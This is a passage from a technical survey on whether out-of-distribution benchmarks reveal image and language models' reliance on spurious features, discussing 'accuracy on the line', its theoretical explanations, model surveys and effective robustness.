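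Experiments with Colored MNIST show the same contrast. In this dataset, devised by Arjovsky and colleagues, the colour of a handwritten digit is correlated with its label. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods stayed accurate on versions where the correlation was +90% or +80%, but did badly where it was −90%. Adding a +70% version to the training data did not fix this, but adding a −80% version brought the worst result much closer to the median. The severity of a test therefore also depends on whether the training data already contain examples that contradict the cue.

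More training data of the same kind would not help. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a spurious feature that changes sign between training and test. The ordinary predictor's mean squared error was about 18 times as large on the test data as on the training data, and the ratio did not shrink as the training set grew.

### Why the size of a shift says little

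One might hope that a sufficiently large shift would expose shortcuts by its size alone. An older body of theory does connect accuracy to the distance between distributions. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, summarise its typical result as

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′),

where acc_D(f) is the accuracy of model f on distribution D, and d(D, D′) is some distance between the training distribution D and the shifted distribution D′. This limits how much a model can lose, but it doesn't guarantee that a model with a shortcut will lose anything.

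Total variation distance, a common measure of the size of a shift, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. In the two-feature example with r = −1, it is 0.68, so no classifier can lose more than 68 percentage points of accuracy. The classifier with equal weights loses 42 points and the one that ignores the landscape loses none, although both face the same shift. The loss depends on whether the shift affects the features that a model uses.

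### Shifts in a random direction

Miller and colleagues wanted to explain a pattern they had measured, called accuracy on the line. Across many models, OOD accuracy rises almost linearly with ID accuracy when both are on the probit scale, which means applying Φ⁻¹, the inverse of Φ, to each. The older theory does not predict this, since it allows models with the same ID accuracy to have very different OOD accuracies.

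In their theoretical model, the label y is again +1 or −1 with equal chances, but the input x now consists of d numbers. In the training distribution, x is normal with mean μy and variance σ² in every direction. The shifted distribution has the same form with new parameters:

μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ.

Here α makes the signal weaker or stronger, and γ changes the amount of noise. The vector Δ has length 1 and a direction drawn at random from all possible directions, and β sets the size of this extra push. The theorem covers linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum θᵀx and answer with its sign. If θ is independent of Δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

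|Φ⁻¹(acc_D′(θ)) − (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc_D(θ))| ≤ (β/(γσ)) √(2 log(2/δ)/d).

All classifiers therefore lie close to one line with slope α/γ, and their distance from it shrinks like 1/√d.

The reason is geometric. On the probit scale, ID accuracy is θᵀμ/(σ‖θ‖), where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. OOD accuracy is α/γ times this number plus a remainder,

(β/(γσ)) · θᵀΔ/‖θ‖.

The last fraction is the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and the direction of the shift. When the number of dimensions d is large, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of around 1/√d, so the remainder is close to zero.

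Miller and colleagues ran a simulation with d = 100,000, α = 0.7, β = 0.5 and γ = 1. With σ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.004 on the probit scale, or less than 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. A classifier with 90% ID accuracy should then score about 81.5% on the shifted data. If the shift had pointed directly against that classifier's weights, it would have scored about 65%. Nearest-neighbour and random-feature classifiers, which are not linear, followed the same line in the simulation.

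### What this implies for a test aimed at nothing in particular

The theorem assumes that θ and Δ are independent. A generic benchmark seems to satisfy this almost by design, since its makers did not see the weights of the models that others would later test. In the two-feature example, by contrast, the shift acts entirely along the landscape feature. Its size is 1 − r, and for the classifier with equal weights, the cosine between θ and Δ is about −0.71. A random direction in 10,000 dimensions would typically give a cosine of about 0.01 in magnitude, so a shift of the same length would move that classifier's probit score by roughly a seventieth as much.

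The rest of the shift does not help reveal shortcuts either. The factor α multiplies the whole of μ, so it weakens core and spurious features in equal proportion. A test set can expose a shortcut only if it breaks the link between the spurious features and the label while the core link holds, and in this setup only the random push Δ could do that. So if real benchmarks behaved like the theorem, every model would lose accuracy on them predictably, and the loss would contain almost no information about which features a given model used.

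Real benchmarks probably do better than this, because real shifts often change the same things that can become shortcuts. A new hospital, for example, differs from the old ones in its dyes and scanners, which can also become linked to the label in the training data by accident. Cues that vary from place to place are therefore more likely both to become shortcuts and to change in a test set from somewhere new. This makes a generic benchmark more likely to reveal a shortcut than a shift in a random direction would be, at least for cues that vary between the places its makers sampled. Miller and colleagues also describe their model as a simple one that reproduces some of the observed patterns, not as a description of real images.

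### Three ways to break the line

Miller and colleagues list changes to their set-up that break the linear trend. If an adversary who knows the models chooses Δ, the relation between ID and OOD accuracy can become highly non-linear. A targeted test is somewhat similar, because its designer picks the shift with a suspected weakness in mind.

Pretraining can also break independence, because the additional data may contain information about the shift. A pretrained model may then lie above the line that the other models follow. Its higher OOD score doesn't necessarily mean that it relies less on shortcuts, since its pretraining data could have included similar images.

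The remaining case is a change in covariance, which describes how much the input varies in each direction. Suppose the training data vary more in some directions than in others, and the shift adds equal noise to all of them. Models that use different directions then lose different amounts of accuracy. As a toy example, take one feature with mean y and standard deviation 1, and a fainter feature with mean 0.1y and standard deviation 0.1. A classifier that uses either feature alone gets 84.1% on the training distribution. Adding noise with standard deviation 1 to both features reduces accuracy to 76.0% for the classifier that uses the stronger feature and to 54.0% for the one that uses the fainter feature.

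Miller and colleagues tested this explanation on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A straight line explained only 44% of the variation in OOD accuracy (on the probit scale) when they added noise of equal strength in all directions, but 93% when they gave the noise the same covariance as the photographs.

This case is the most favourable to generic benchmarks, because the noise separates models by the features they use without anyone having to name those features. But it separates faint features from strong ones, and a faint feature can be core rather than spurious, like a hairline fracture in an X-ray.

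### When a shift counts against spurious features

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions that a shift must meet to reveal a model's reliance on spurious features. They had stated the central idea informally in a workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024). The OOD data should reverse the correlation between the spurious features and the label, or sufficiently reduce its signal-to-noise ratio (the strength of the correlation relative to the features' random variation).

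The two-feature example can express both routes if the variance of the spurious feature in the test set is allowed to change as well, from 1 to s². The OOD accuracy of a classifier with weight a is then Φ((1 + ra)/√(1 + a²s²)), while a classifier that uses only the core feature still has an accuracy of Φ(1). The test counts against the spurious feature exactly when

(1 + ra)/√(1 + a²s²) < 1.

If the link has vanished or reversed (r ≤ 0), this holds for every positive a. If some of the link remains (r > 0), it holds when

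s² > r² + 2r/a.

For the classifier with equal weights, this gives the earlier threshold of r below 0.41 if the variance stays at 1. The inequality also holds at r = 1 if s² is above 3. In that case the landscape still goes with the animal on average, but it varies so much that a classifier would do better to ignore it.

In this small model, the inequality is necessary and sufficient for the core-only classifier to perform better. Salaudeen and colleagues also describe their conditions for distribution shifts as necessary and sufficient. But the abstract of Salaudeen's 2025 talk on the work, MIT LIDS's *Autonomy Tea Talk*, describes them only as sufficient and "in some cases necessary". Sufficiency is therefore the firmer claim, and whether a shift that doesn't meet the conditions must fail as a test probably depends on further assumptions.

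A benchmark is misspecified if its shift does not penalise the spurious features it is meant to test for, as in the case of r = 0.8. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about the work, explains the term using models that rely on every correlation in the training data and still do well on the OOD data. The article also describes a model that learned to recognise a collapsed lung partly by the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. X-rays from another hospital might look quite different and still show the tube in most patients with a collapsed lung. This test set would have a clear distribution shift and an r close to 1. Using X-rays taken before treatment would bring r close to 0.

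The two-feature example shows why accuracy on the line disappears once the conditions hold. ID accuracy rises as a increases to 1. If r is zero or negative, OOD accuracy falls over the same range, so models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy, a pattern known as accuracy on the inverse line. If r is between 0 and 0.41, OOD accuracy first rises a little and then falls below its starting point. In both cases, models that differ mainly in their reliance on the landscape will not show a strong positive trend between ID and OOD accuracy.

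Anyone with scores for many models can check whether the trend is positive without knowing any of the features, so the trend's sign is close to a hypothesis-free signal. Checking the inequality directly requires values for r and s, which means identifying the spurious feature and measuring it.

This signal can miss a shortcut, though, because the argument assumes that the models differ in how much they rely on the cue. Suppose that they all give the landscape a weight of 0.5 and differ only in how clearly they pick up the animal's shape, so that the core feature has mean my, with a larger m for better models. At r = −1, the probit of OOD accuracy is then the probit of ID accuracy minus 0.89. A model with m = 1 falls from 91.0% to 67.3%, and one with m = 2 falls from 98.7% to 91.0%. The points form a perfect rising line, although the test set reverses the spurious link and every model loses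 accuracy by relying on it. So a strong positive trend suggests that models that rely more on a spurious feature do not do worse, but it can also arise because they all rely on it equally. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue from subsets of existing benchmarks, in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, that averaging may hide the pattern too.

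### Models that make the same mistakes

Another explanation of the line is based on how similar models are. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, start from the observation that image classifiers get the same pictures right far more often than their accuracies alone would imply. They assume nothing about normal distributions or random directions. For two models, they define the dominance probability as the chance that the less accurate one classifies an example correctly while the more accurate one gets it wrong. Among pairs of 66 ImageNet models, this probability was always below 0.09, and it was below 0.05 for 76% of the pairs.

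Their other ingredient is a special notion of closeness between the original distribution P and the shifted distribution Q. For any three models, each example falls into one of eight patterns, such as "the first two right, the third wrong". Leaving out the patterns in which all three are right or all three are wrong, Mania and Sra require that each remaining pattern A satisfies

−ν₁ + (1 − δ₁) P(A) ≤ Q(A) ≤ ν₂ + (1 + δ₂) P(A).

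The small numbers δ and ν limit how much more or less common a pattern can become. These limits held for ImageNet and its near copy ImageNetV2 with δ₁ = 0.31, δ₂ = 0.38, ν₁ = 0.005 and ν₂ = 0.008.

Neither a limit on the shift nor low dominance probabilities are enough alone to keep models close to a line. Mania and Sra construct three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% and dominance probabilities of zero. Without a limit on the shift, their accuracies can become 50%, 90% and 90%, which puts the middle model 20 points off the line through the other two. If the limits measured for ImageNetV2 apply but the models make their errors independently, the middle model can still be 16.3 points off. With both conditions, it can be at most 5.5 points off. If the dominance probabilities are up to 0.05, which is closer to what real models show, the maximum rises to 8.4 points, and a better-placed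 line halves that maximum.

Their account needs fewer assumptions than the Gaussian model and fits the data about as well. For the 66 ImageNet models, a line with one bend explains 99.7% of the variation in ImageNetV2 accuracy, compared with 99.8% for a straight line on the probit scale.

A shift exposes a shortcut when it makes a rare kind of disagreement between classifiers common. In the two-feature example, the core-only classifier is right and the equal-weights classifier wrong on only 2.7% of the pictures in the training distribution, so the two are very similar by Mania and Sra's measure. At r = −1, the figure rises to 35.4%. If the two distributions were as close as Mania and Sra found ImageNet and ImageNetV2 to be, it would have been at most about 5%.

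Mania and Sra do not know why models are similar, but they mention training data and model design as possible reasons. The reason matters for shortcuts because models that learned the same spurious features from the same data will fail on the same shifted pictures and still form a neat line. Mania and Sra expect a model to leave the line if it is unlike earlier models or if its results show that the two distributions are less close than they seemed. In a February 2021 revision, they guessed that CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned pictures from many sources, was unlike the earlier models, but they left the analysis to later work.

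### Noisy labels as another cause of an inverse trend

A broken shortcut can turn the line downwards, but *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a process that makes it harder to infer a broken shortcut from a downward line. The paper divides the input into signal features, which determine the label, and nuisance features, which are irrelevant to it. The shift affects only the nuisance features. A classifier could ignore these and still predict the true label, but one trained on data with wrong labels may use them. Signal features cannot explain a wrong label, so a model that fits every training example has to use nuisance features to memorise the mislabelled ones.

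Their theorem concerns a linear classifier that uses k nuisance features. The weights on these features have sizes between τ and M. The shift pushes them, on average, against the classifier's weights, and γ measures how strongly. (This γ is unrelated to the one in the theorem of Miller and colleagues.) If C is the largest score that the classifier gives to any example it labels positive, and C is at most τγk, then the chance that the shift flips the prediction for such an example is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), with

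Γ = k(τγ − C/k)²/(2σ²M²),

where σ bounds the random variation of the shift in each feature. Each nuisance feature adds a small push in the wrong direction, and the pushes add up. For instance, with τ = M = 0.1 and γ = σ = C = 1, the guaranteed chance of a flip is 15% for 12 nuisance features and 92% for 20.

A larger training set can make this worse because, at a fixed rate of wrong labels, it contains more wrong labels, and the classifier uses more nuisance features to memorise them. Sanyal and colleagues simulated data with one signal feature and 299 nuisance features. Larger training sets raised both ID and OOD accuracy when all the labels were correct, but lowered OOD accuracy while still raising ID accuracy when some were wrong.

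They found the same reversal in images. On Colored MNIST, they trained small networks to zero training error, then tested them on data with clean labels and a weaker link between colour and label. The relation between ID and OOD accuracy was positive when few training labels were wrong and negative when many were. They also trained more than 400 models on satellite images with an artificial link between region and label. The relation was negative for models that fully fitted labels corrupted with a probability of 0.5. It was positive for models trained on clean labels, and more weakly positive for models that had not fully fitted the noisy labels.

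In Sanyal and colleagues' image experiments, the negative trend needed both the spurious correlation and label noise. A reversed correlation is enough by itself in the two-feature example, but their Colored MNIST test only weakened the correlation, so the two results don't conflict. The absence of a downward trend is therefore poor evidence that models are free of shortcuts. A downward trend may also reflect memorised errors rather than a cue that correlated with the label, since the theorem requires only irrelevant features. The satellite result used a noise rate of one half, far above what one would expect in a carefully made dataset, so it is better evidence that the mechanism can occur than of how often it does.

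Sanyal and colleagues argue that even a slight misalignment between a classifier and the shift is enough, since exact perpendicularity is unlikely. In their own simulation, however, the trend was negative when the shift lay within 45° of the direction that hurts the classifier most, and became more positive as the angle grew towards 90°. This is less encouraging for generic tests, because a random direction in high dimensions is almost always close to 90° from the most harmful one. In both theories, therefore, the most important factor is whether the shift happens to point against the features that the models use.

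### One score, many explanations

Even when a shift lowers a model's score, the drop doesn't show which cue was responsible. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 92.1% on ID data to 76.0% on a new test set. In the two-feature example, the model may give equal weight to the animal's shape and the landscape, and the test set may have removed the link between landscape and label. The model may instead combine shape with camera angle, and the test set may have removed the link between that angle and the label. Or it may use two core features and no shortcut, and poorer pictures in the test set may have doubled the standard deviation of both features. All three cases give exactly these two accuracies. Swapping only the landscapes would lower the score in the first case and leave it unchanged in the others, but that is a targeted test, not a generic shift.

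Adding more test sets helps only to a limited extent. If a linear model uses K features and a test set multiplies the mean of feature k by r_k, each OOD score gives one equation in the K unknown weights. Solving for the weights requires about K test sets that shift the features in different ways. It also requires the values of r_k, which nobody can measure for a feature they have not identified.

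Recent methods that try to identify spurious features from several environments have similar requirements. *From Training to Deployment* (2026) proposes a measure of how much a trained model's sensitivity to each feature varies between environments. Sensitivity should stay constant for causal features and change with the shift for spurious ones. The measure identifies spurious features exactly in a linear model where they shift and the causal features do not. Users are supposed to check beforehand that their environments differ enough and that the shift is mainly in spurious features, which requires them to know already much of what the method is meant to identify.

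*An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), which studies systems that detect faked voices, distinguishes the two kinds of failure by which models they affect. A change of domain degrades almost any model, while a broken shortcut is a "selective failure" of the models that depend on it. Comparing models could therefore help tell the two apart, but only if some of them don't rely on the shortcut. The paper's own diagnosis uses controlled interventions that alter an estimate of the suspected cue while preserving the features that matter.

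## Surveys of many models: accuracy on the line

Researchers found the linear pattern while checking for a different problem. By 2018 they had been tuning image classifiers against the same few test sets for almost ten years, so some of the apparent progress could have come from models that merely suited those images. To test this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new CIFAR-10 test set as similar to the original as they could make it (*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, 2018).

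### Old tests with new pictures

CIFAR-10's images came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small images filed under keywords. Recht and colleagues built a new set from about 2,000 other images in the same collection, using the same keywords in the same proportions. One researcher picked candidates following the original instructions, a second removed doubtful ones, and nobody ran a classifier on the images until the set was complete.

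They then scored 30 models. Every model did worse on the new pictures, and widely used networks fell from about 93% to 85%. But the ranking hardly changed, and a straight line described the results well:

new accuracy ≈ 1.62 × old accuracy − 65.5 points.

Each extra point of accuracy on the old test went with about 1.6 extra points on the new one. If years of tuning had fitted the models to the old pictures, the latest models should have gained little on the new ones.

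Some models departed slightly from the line. Cutout, a training method that hides part of each picture, added 0.12 points to one network's score on the old test and about 1.5 points on the new one. A difference like that would interest someone looking for shortcuts, but with 2,000 pictures each score has an error margin of about a point.

A year later, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* reported the same pattern for ImageNetV2, its set of 10,000 new photographs from Flickr. This time the slope was 1.11.

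This study also compared three versions of the new ImageNet set. They differed in average selection rate, which is the share of Mechanical Turk workers who picked a picture as showing a given class. The researchers matched the main version to the original set on this rate, which averaged 73%, and the models' accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original pictures. In the second version the rate averaged 85%, and accuracy was 3.2 points lower. In the third it averaged 93%, and accuracy was 2.1 points higher. All the pictures came from the same pool, the researchers had checked the labels by hand, and the models lay close to a line in each version.

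So the size of the fall depended heavily on a detail of how the pictures were selected, which has no obvious link to shortcuts (although pictures that most people select may also have more typical backgrounds). Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later remeasured the shares and corrected for a bias in the matching that the near-perfect line had not revealed. This correction left only the 3.6 points mentioned earlier unexplained.

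### Why the plots use the probit scale

The slopes above 1 seem to say that better models are also more robust. Whether they are depends on how one measures the loss, as three of the CIFAR-10 models in the 2019 study illustrate:

| Model | Old test | New test | Fall in points | Old test, probit | New test, probit | Fall on probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features (an older, shallow method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 1.063 | 0.616 | 0.447 |
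| ResNet with 110 layers | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 1.514 | 1.045 | 0.469 |
| Best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 2.144 | 1.695 | 0.449 |

The shallow method lost over four times as many percentage points as the best network, but on the probit scale all three models lost nearly the same amount. A straight line also fits better on the probit scale. A line through the first and last models predicts 85.7% for the ResNet on that scale, and 86.9% using raw percentages. The actual figure was 85.2%.

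The reason is that percentages compress differences near 100%. A rise from 90% to 95% halves the errors, and on the probit scale it is as large as a rise from 50% to about 64%.

### More than 3,000 models

Both reproductions had copied their originals closely, and most of the models were neural networks of related designs. Miller and colleagues tested how widely the pattern held. For each pair of distributions, they trained many models on data from the first, varying the method, settings, random seed and amount of data. They measured each model's accuracy on an ID and an OOD test set, then plotted the two accuracies as one point, using the probit scale for both. They trained more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 evaluations, including some of partly trained models. Besides neural networks, the models included nearest-neighbour classifiers, random forests, support vector machines and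 other methods that work directly on pixels.

R² is the share of the variation in OOD scores that a straight line accounts for, so a value of 1 would put every point exactly on the line. These are some of the results:

| Training data | What changes in the test | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Another close reproduction (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same classes, pictures from ImageNet's collection (CINIC-10) | 0.991 | 949 |
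| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | Close reproduction (ImageNetV2) | 0.996 | 219 |
| YCB-Objects (find the position and orientation of an object) | Background textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| FMoW-WILDS | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, networks pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, networks trained from scratch | Cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

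For a given R², models deviate more from the fitted line when their scores are more spread out. Suppose the OOD scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 on the probit scale. With an R² of 0.995, the typical deviation from the line is 0.6 × √0.005, or about 0.04, which is roughly one percentage point for a model with 85% accuracy. With an R² of 0.44, it would be about ten points. On the tightest lines, therefore, two models with the same ID accuracy seldom differ by more than a couple of points on the shifted data. Miller and colleagues conjectured that for several of these shifts, including ImageNetV2 and FMoW, ID accuracy determines OOD accuracy to within one point for models that use ERM and train only on ID data.

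ObjectNet is a harder case because it was designed to catch networks that exploit typical backgrounds, poses and camera angles. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) fitted lines to 78 standard ImageNet models on a logit scale, which behaves much like the probit. The fit was 1.00 for ImageNetV2, 0.95 for ObjectNet and 0.83 for YTBB-Robust, a set of video frames whose categories match ImageNet's poorly. If some networks had exploited the usual backgrounds far more than others of equal accuracy, their ObjectNet scores should have scattered widely, but they scattered only somewhat more than on ImageNetV2. Either networks of equal accuracy exploited these cues to a similar degree, or the drop in accuracy on ObjectNet came largely from something else, such as clutter.

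### Moving along the line

Miller and colleagues also changed one aspect of training at a time. For CIFAR-10 they varied hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as a network's depth and learning rate. They also scored networks after each of 350 passes through the training data, and trained others on random subsets of 1,000 to 40,000 of the 50,000 pictures. Each change raised or lowered both accuracies together, keeping the points on the line already fitted to the other models. R² was about 0.99 for CIFAR-10.2, and the pattern also held for CINIC-10 and artificial fog. For FMoW, R² was above 0.99 for average accuracy and above 0.91 for accuracy in the worst region.

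The result for training time is perhaps the most surprising one for shortcuts. If a network relied on a fragile cue early in training and later on the object itself, its point should leave the line for a while and then return. No such departure appeared. Either reliance on any such cue changed in step with accuracy, or the shifted pictures did not disturb the cue.

Training on more data of the same kind did not move models off the line either. Pretraining on other data sometimes did, but not for networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10 or FMoW.

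### Where the line fits poorly

Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions to the pattern. For the Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 pictures discussed earlier, R² was 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the pictures. Out of 19 kinds of artificial damage to CIFAR-10, they singled out eight with very clean lines. They did not know why the same kinds of damage gave tighter lines on ImageNet. The fit was also weak for the tumour slides in Camelyon17.

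In an earlier version of iWildCam, the makers split the pictures from the training cameras at random, so one frame of a burst could be in the training set and the next in the ID test set. Pretrained networks then had almost the same high ID score but very different scores at new cameras, and their points formed a nearly vertical line. The makers later split the pictures by date, and the relation became much clearer. The OOD test used new cameras in both versions. So a weak correlation can come from an ID test that is so easy that different models get nearly the same score.

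Too few independent test pictures can have a similar effect. Miller and colleagues trained models to tell aeroplanes from cats, then built test sets of the same size from different numbers of distinct pictures per class, distorting pictures repeatedly to make up the total. R² was 0.66 with very few distinct pictures and rose to 0.94 with hundreds. In iWildCam, many species appear in ten or fewer test pictures, so measurement error may explain part of the low R² of 0.536 for networks trained from scratch.

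These cases matter because a loose relation is not enough to show that a benchmark can detect shortcuts. Models that use different cues would scatter, but so would similar models on a noisy test.

### Does an OOD score only repeat the ID score?

Miller and colleagues point out that where a tight line holds, the best model on the ID test is also the best choice for the shifted data. A shortcut detector should separate two models with the same ID accuracy if only one relies on a fragile cue. But among more than a thousand models tested on CIFAR-10.2, those with the same ID accuracy scored almost the same. When used to compare models trained by ERM on the same data, such a benchmark therefore mostly remeasures ID accuracy.

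The benchmark may still contain information about shortcuts. R² measures how closely the models follow a line, so it doesn't change if every model moves down by the same amount on the plot's probit-scaled vertical axis. The lines for the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet reproductions lay below the line of equal accuracy, except on the third version of the new ImageNet set, where accuracy rose. The models' shared loss has at least three possible explanations, each of which can produce the loss of about 0.45 on the probit scale in the CIFAR-10 example.

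**No harmful shortcut.** The new pictures may simply be harder. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* offers a small model of this, in which model j has a skill sⱼ and the pictures in test set k have difficulties with mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ. If the chance of a correct answer is Φ(skill − difficulty), then

accuracy of model j on test set k = Φ((sⱼ − μₖ)/√(σₖ² + 1)).

On the probit scale, accuracies on any two such test sets lie exactly on a line. If the spread of difficulty is the same in both, the slope is 1 and every model's probit accuracy drops by (μ₂ − μ₁)/√(σ² + 1). The calculation involves no cues, but the 2019 study presents it as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

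The cow classifiers that all gave the landscape a weight of 0.5 also fell exactly on a line with a slope of 1. On a test set where the landscape carries no information, each of them loses 0.5/√1.25, or about 0.447, entirely because the shortcut no longer works.

**A shortcut that still works.** In the final case, the new pictures are harder, as in the first case, but part of each model's "skill" is using a cue that the new pictures preserve. The loss is still 0.45, and none of it comes from the cue, which raises scores on both tests. This case is quite plausible for close reproductions, since researchers took the new pictures from the same source by the same rules.

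The three scatter plots would look identical. Adding more models would only give a more precise estimate of the line's slope and height, and the explanations predict the same values for both. Choosing between them requires different information, such as models known to differ in their use of a cue, or images in which someone has changed the cue.

Some existing evidence makes shortcuts a slightly more likely explanation for the loss in accuracy. People do about equally well on the original and reproduced pictures, as Miller and colleagues note, but the new pictures could still be harder for networks for reasons other than shortcuts, such as smaller objects or unusual poses. Networks trained on ImageNet and never on CIFAR-10 lost less accuracy between CIFAR-10 and its reproduction, though they still lost some. This suggests that part of the usual loss comes from patterns specific to CIFAR-10's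 training data.

The variety of methods on the line is also evidence against one version of the second explanation. A nearest-neighbour classifier that compares raw pixels presumably depends heavily on overall colour, such as the blue behind an aeroplane. If the reproductions had broken the link between colour and class, such classifiers should have fallen below the networks' line. They did not, so the link seems more likely to have survived.

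Mania and Sra note that two ImageNet models are both right or both wrong on a picture about 25 percentage points more often than they would be if their errors were independent. The models may have learned the same spurious features, but they may also just have trouble with the same difficult pictures, so shared mistakes alone don't show that models share a shortcut.

Even a model that falls off the line may not be using different features. Miller and colleagues describe a classifier that sometimes ignores its input and guesses. If the 110-layer ResNet guessed at random half the time, its accuracy would be 51.8% on the old CIFAR-10 test and 47.6% on the new one. The line through the other two models in the table predicts about 34% on the new test, so the half-guessing network would look unusually robust even though it relies on the same cues as the original.

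### Language and vision-language models since 2025

Most of the models in these surveys are from 2020 or earlier. For language models, the closest thing to a successor is the work of Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, who used more than 6,000 checkpoints (saved states of models during training). They compared losses instead of accuracies, where the loss measures how little probability a model gives to the correct text. The loss L_y on one dataset followed the loss L_x on another along a curve,

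L_y ≈ K(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y,

where E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that models trained on the given data can reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. The curve hardly moved when they changed the size of the model, the length of text it could take in or the settings of the training algorithm. Even replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which has a quite different design, made little difference. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially. Two Llama models of about 417 million parameters both had an average validation loss of 3.58, but their average loss on the test tasks was 4.04 after training on one collection of web text and 4.78 after training on another.

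This fits the idea that models learn whatever regularities their shared data contain, sound or spurious. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open whether the different designs arrive at similar solutions. They also say they had no paired ID and OOD datasets, so they compared general text with ordinary benchmark tasks. Their curves are therefore related to accuracy on the line but are not a direct test of it.

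There is less evidence for models that take in both pictures and text. *OODBench* (2026) reports 86.7% accuracy for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on its ID data, and 74.9% and 58.9% on two OOD sets. Such drops do not show whether OOD accuracy tracks ID accuracy across models. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) comes closer to addressing that question. It scores eight models on three benchmarks for how well their intermediate steps are grounded in what they see. Among models whose accuracy differed by at most one point, those with the higher grounding score lost 4–7% less on OOD data. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between grounding and the accuracy a model retained was 0.68.

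If this holds up, ID accuracy does not determine OOD accuracy for such models, and the differences in OOD accuracy are related to whether the models use the relevant evidence. However, the sample is small, and its 24 data points are not independent because each model appears three times. The paper gives a 95% interval of 0.76 to 0.91 for the uncorrected correlation of 0.83, but the usual formula would give about 0.64 to 0.92 even if all 24 points were independent.

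Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, asked what remains in OOD scores once ID accuracy is taken out. They note that researchers who see a high score on one OOD set typically assume that the model does not rely on spurious features. To check whether success on one set carries over to others, they trained two families of language models, OPT and OLMo 2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and scored them repeatedly during training on seven OOD sets. For each set d they predicted the OOD score at step t from the ID score and kept the remainder,

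eₜ(d) = OOD scoreₜ(d) − predicted scoreₜ(d).

They then correlated the remainders for each pair of sets. If a positive remainder meant that a model was generally free of shortcuts, a model that did better than expected on one set should also do better than expected on the others. The correlations were positive for some pairs and negative for others, and the sign for a given pair could change from one model to another. Using larger models or a different training set did not make the correlations more consistent.

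The choice of test can change how two models compare. After training on the SNLI dataset, the largest OPT and OLMo 2 models had ID accuracies of 96.1% and 98.0%. On MNLI, a broader dataset of the same kind, they scored 86.0% and 84.1%, so on that test alone they would have seemed about equally good. But on PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words, the OPT model scored 49.7%, no better than chance, while the OLMo 2 model scored 69.6%. Boglioni and colleagues studied only one task and models of at most 32 billion parameters, small by 2026 standards, and they could not rule out that some test sentences had appeared in the pretraining data.

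## Surveys of many models: effective robustness

When models lie close to a line, most of what an OOD score contains is already in the ID score. The remaining information is in how far each model lies from the line. In 2020, Taori and colleagues proposed a measure of this distance called effective robustness. It is a model's OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy that one would expect from its ID accuracy:

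effective robustness of f = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f)),

where β is a curve fitted to a baseline set of models.

Suppose the baseline is a line through the origin with a slope of 0.7 on the probit scale, as in the simulation by Miller and colleagues. A model with 84.1% ID accuracy has a probit score of 1.0, so the line predicts an OOD probit score of 0.7, or 75.8% accuracy. If the model scores 80% OOD, its effective robustness is 4.2 percentage points. If it scores 75.8%, its effective robustness is zero, even though its accuracy fell by more than eight points. Effective robustness is measured in percentage points, so the same probit distance above the line gives a smaller value near the top of the scale. For a model with 97.7% ID accuracy, the distance that gave 4.2 points would give only 1.9.

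Taori and colleagues illustrate the need for such a measure with two imaginary models. One falls from 80% ID accuracy to 75% OOD accuracy, and the other from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher OOD accuracy, but it loses 14 points instead of five. Taori and colleagues also define relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy when someone modifies a model's training. A modification can raise effective robustness by lowering ID accuracy more than OOD accuracy, so they look for gains in both effective and relative robustness.

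### What helped ImageNet models in 2020

Taori and colleagues scored 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. They fitted the baseline to 78 standard models, which were trained on ImageNet without any special method for robustness. The others included 86 models that used a robustness method, such as adversarial training, and 30 trained on much more data. The test conditions included seven natural shifts, which use unmodified images, and many synthetic shifts, in which a program alters existing images.

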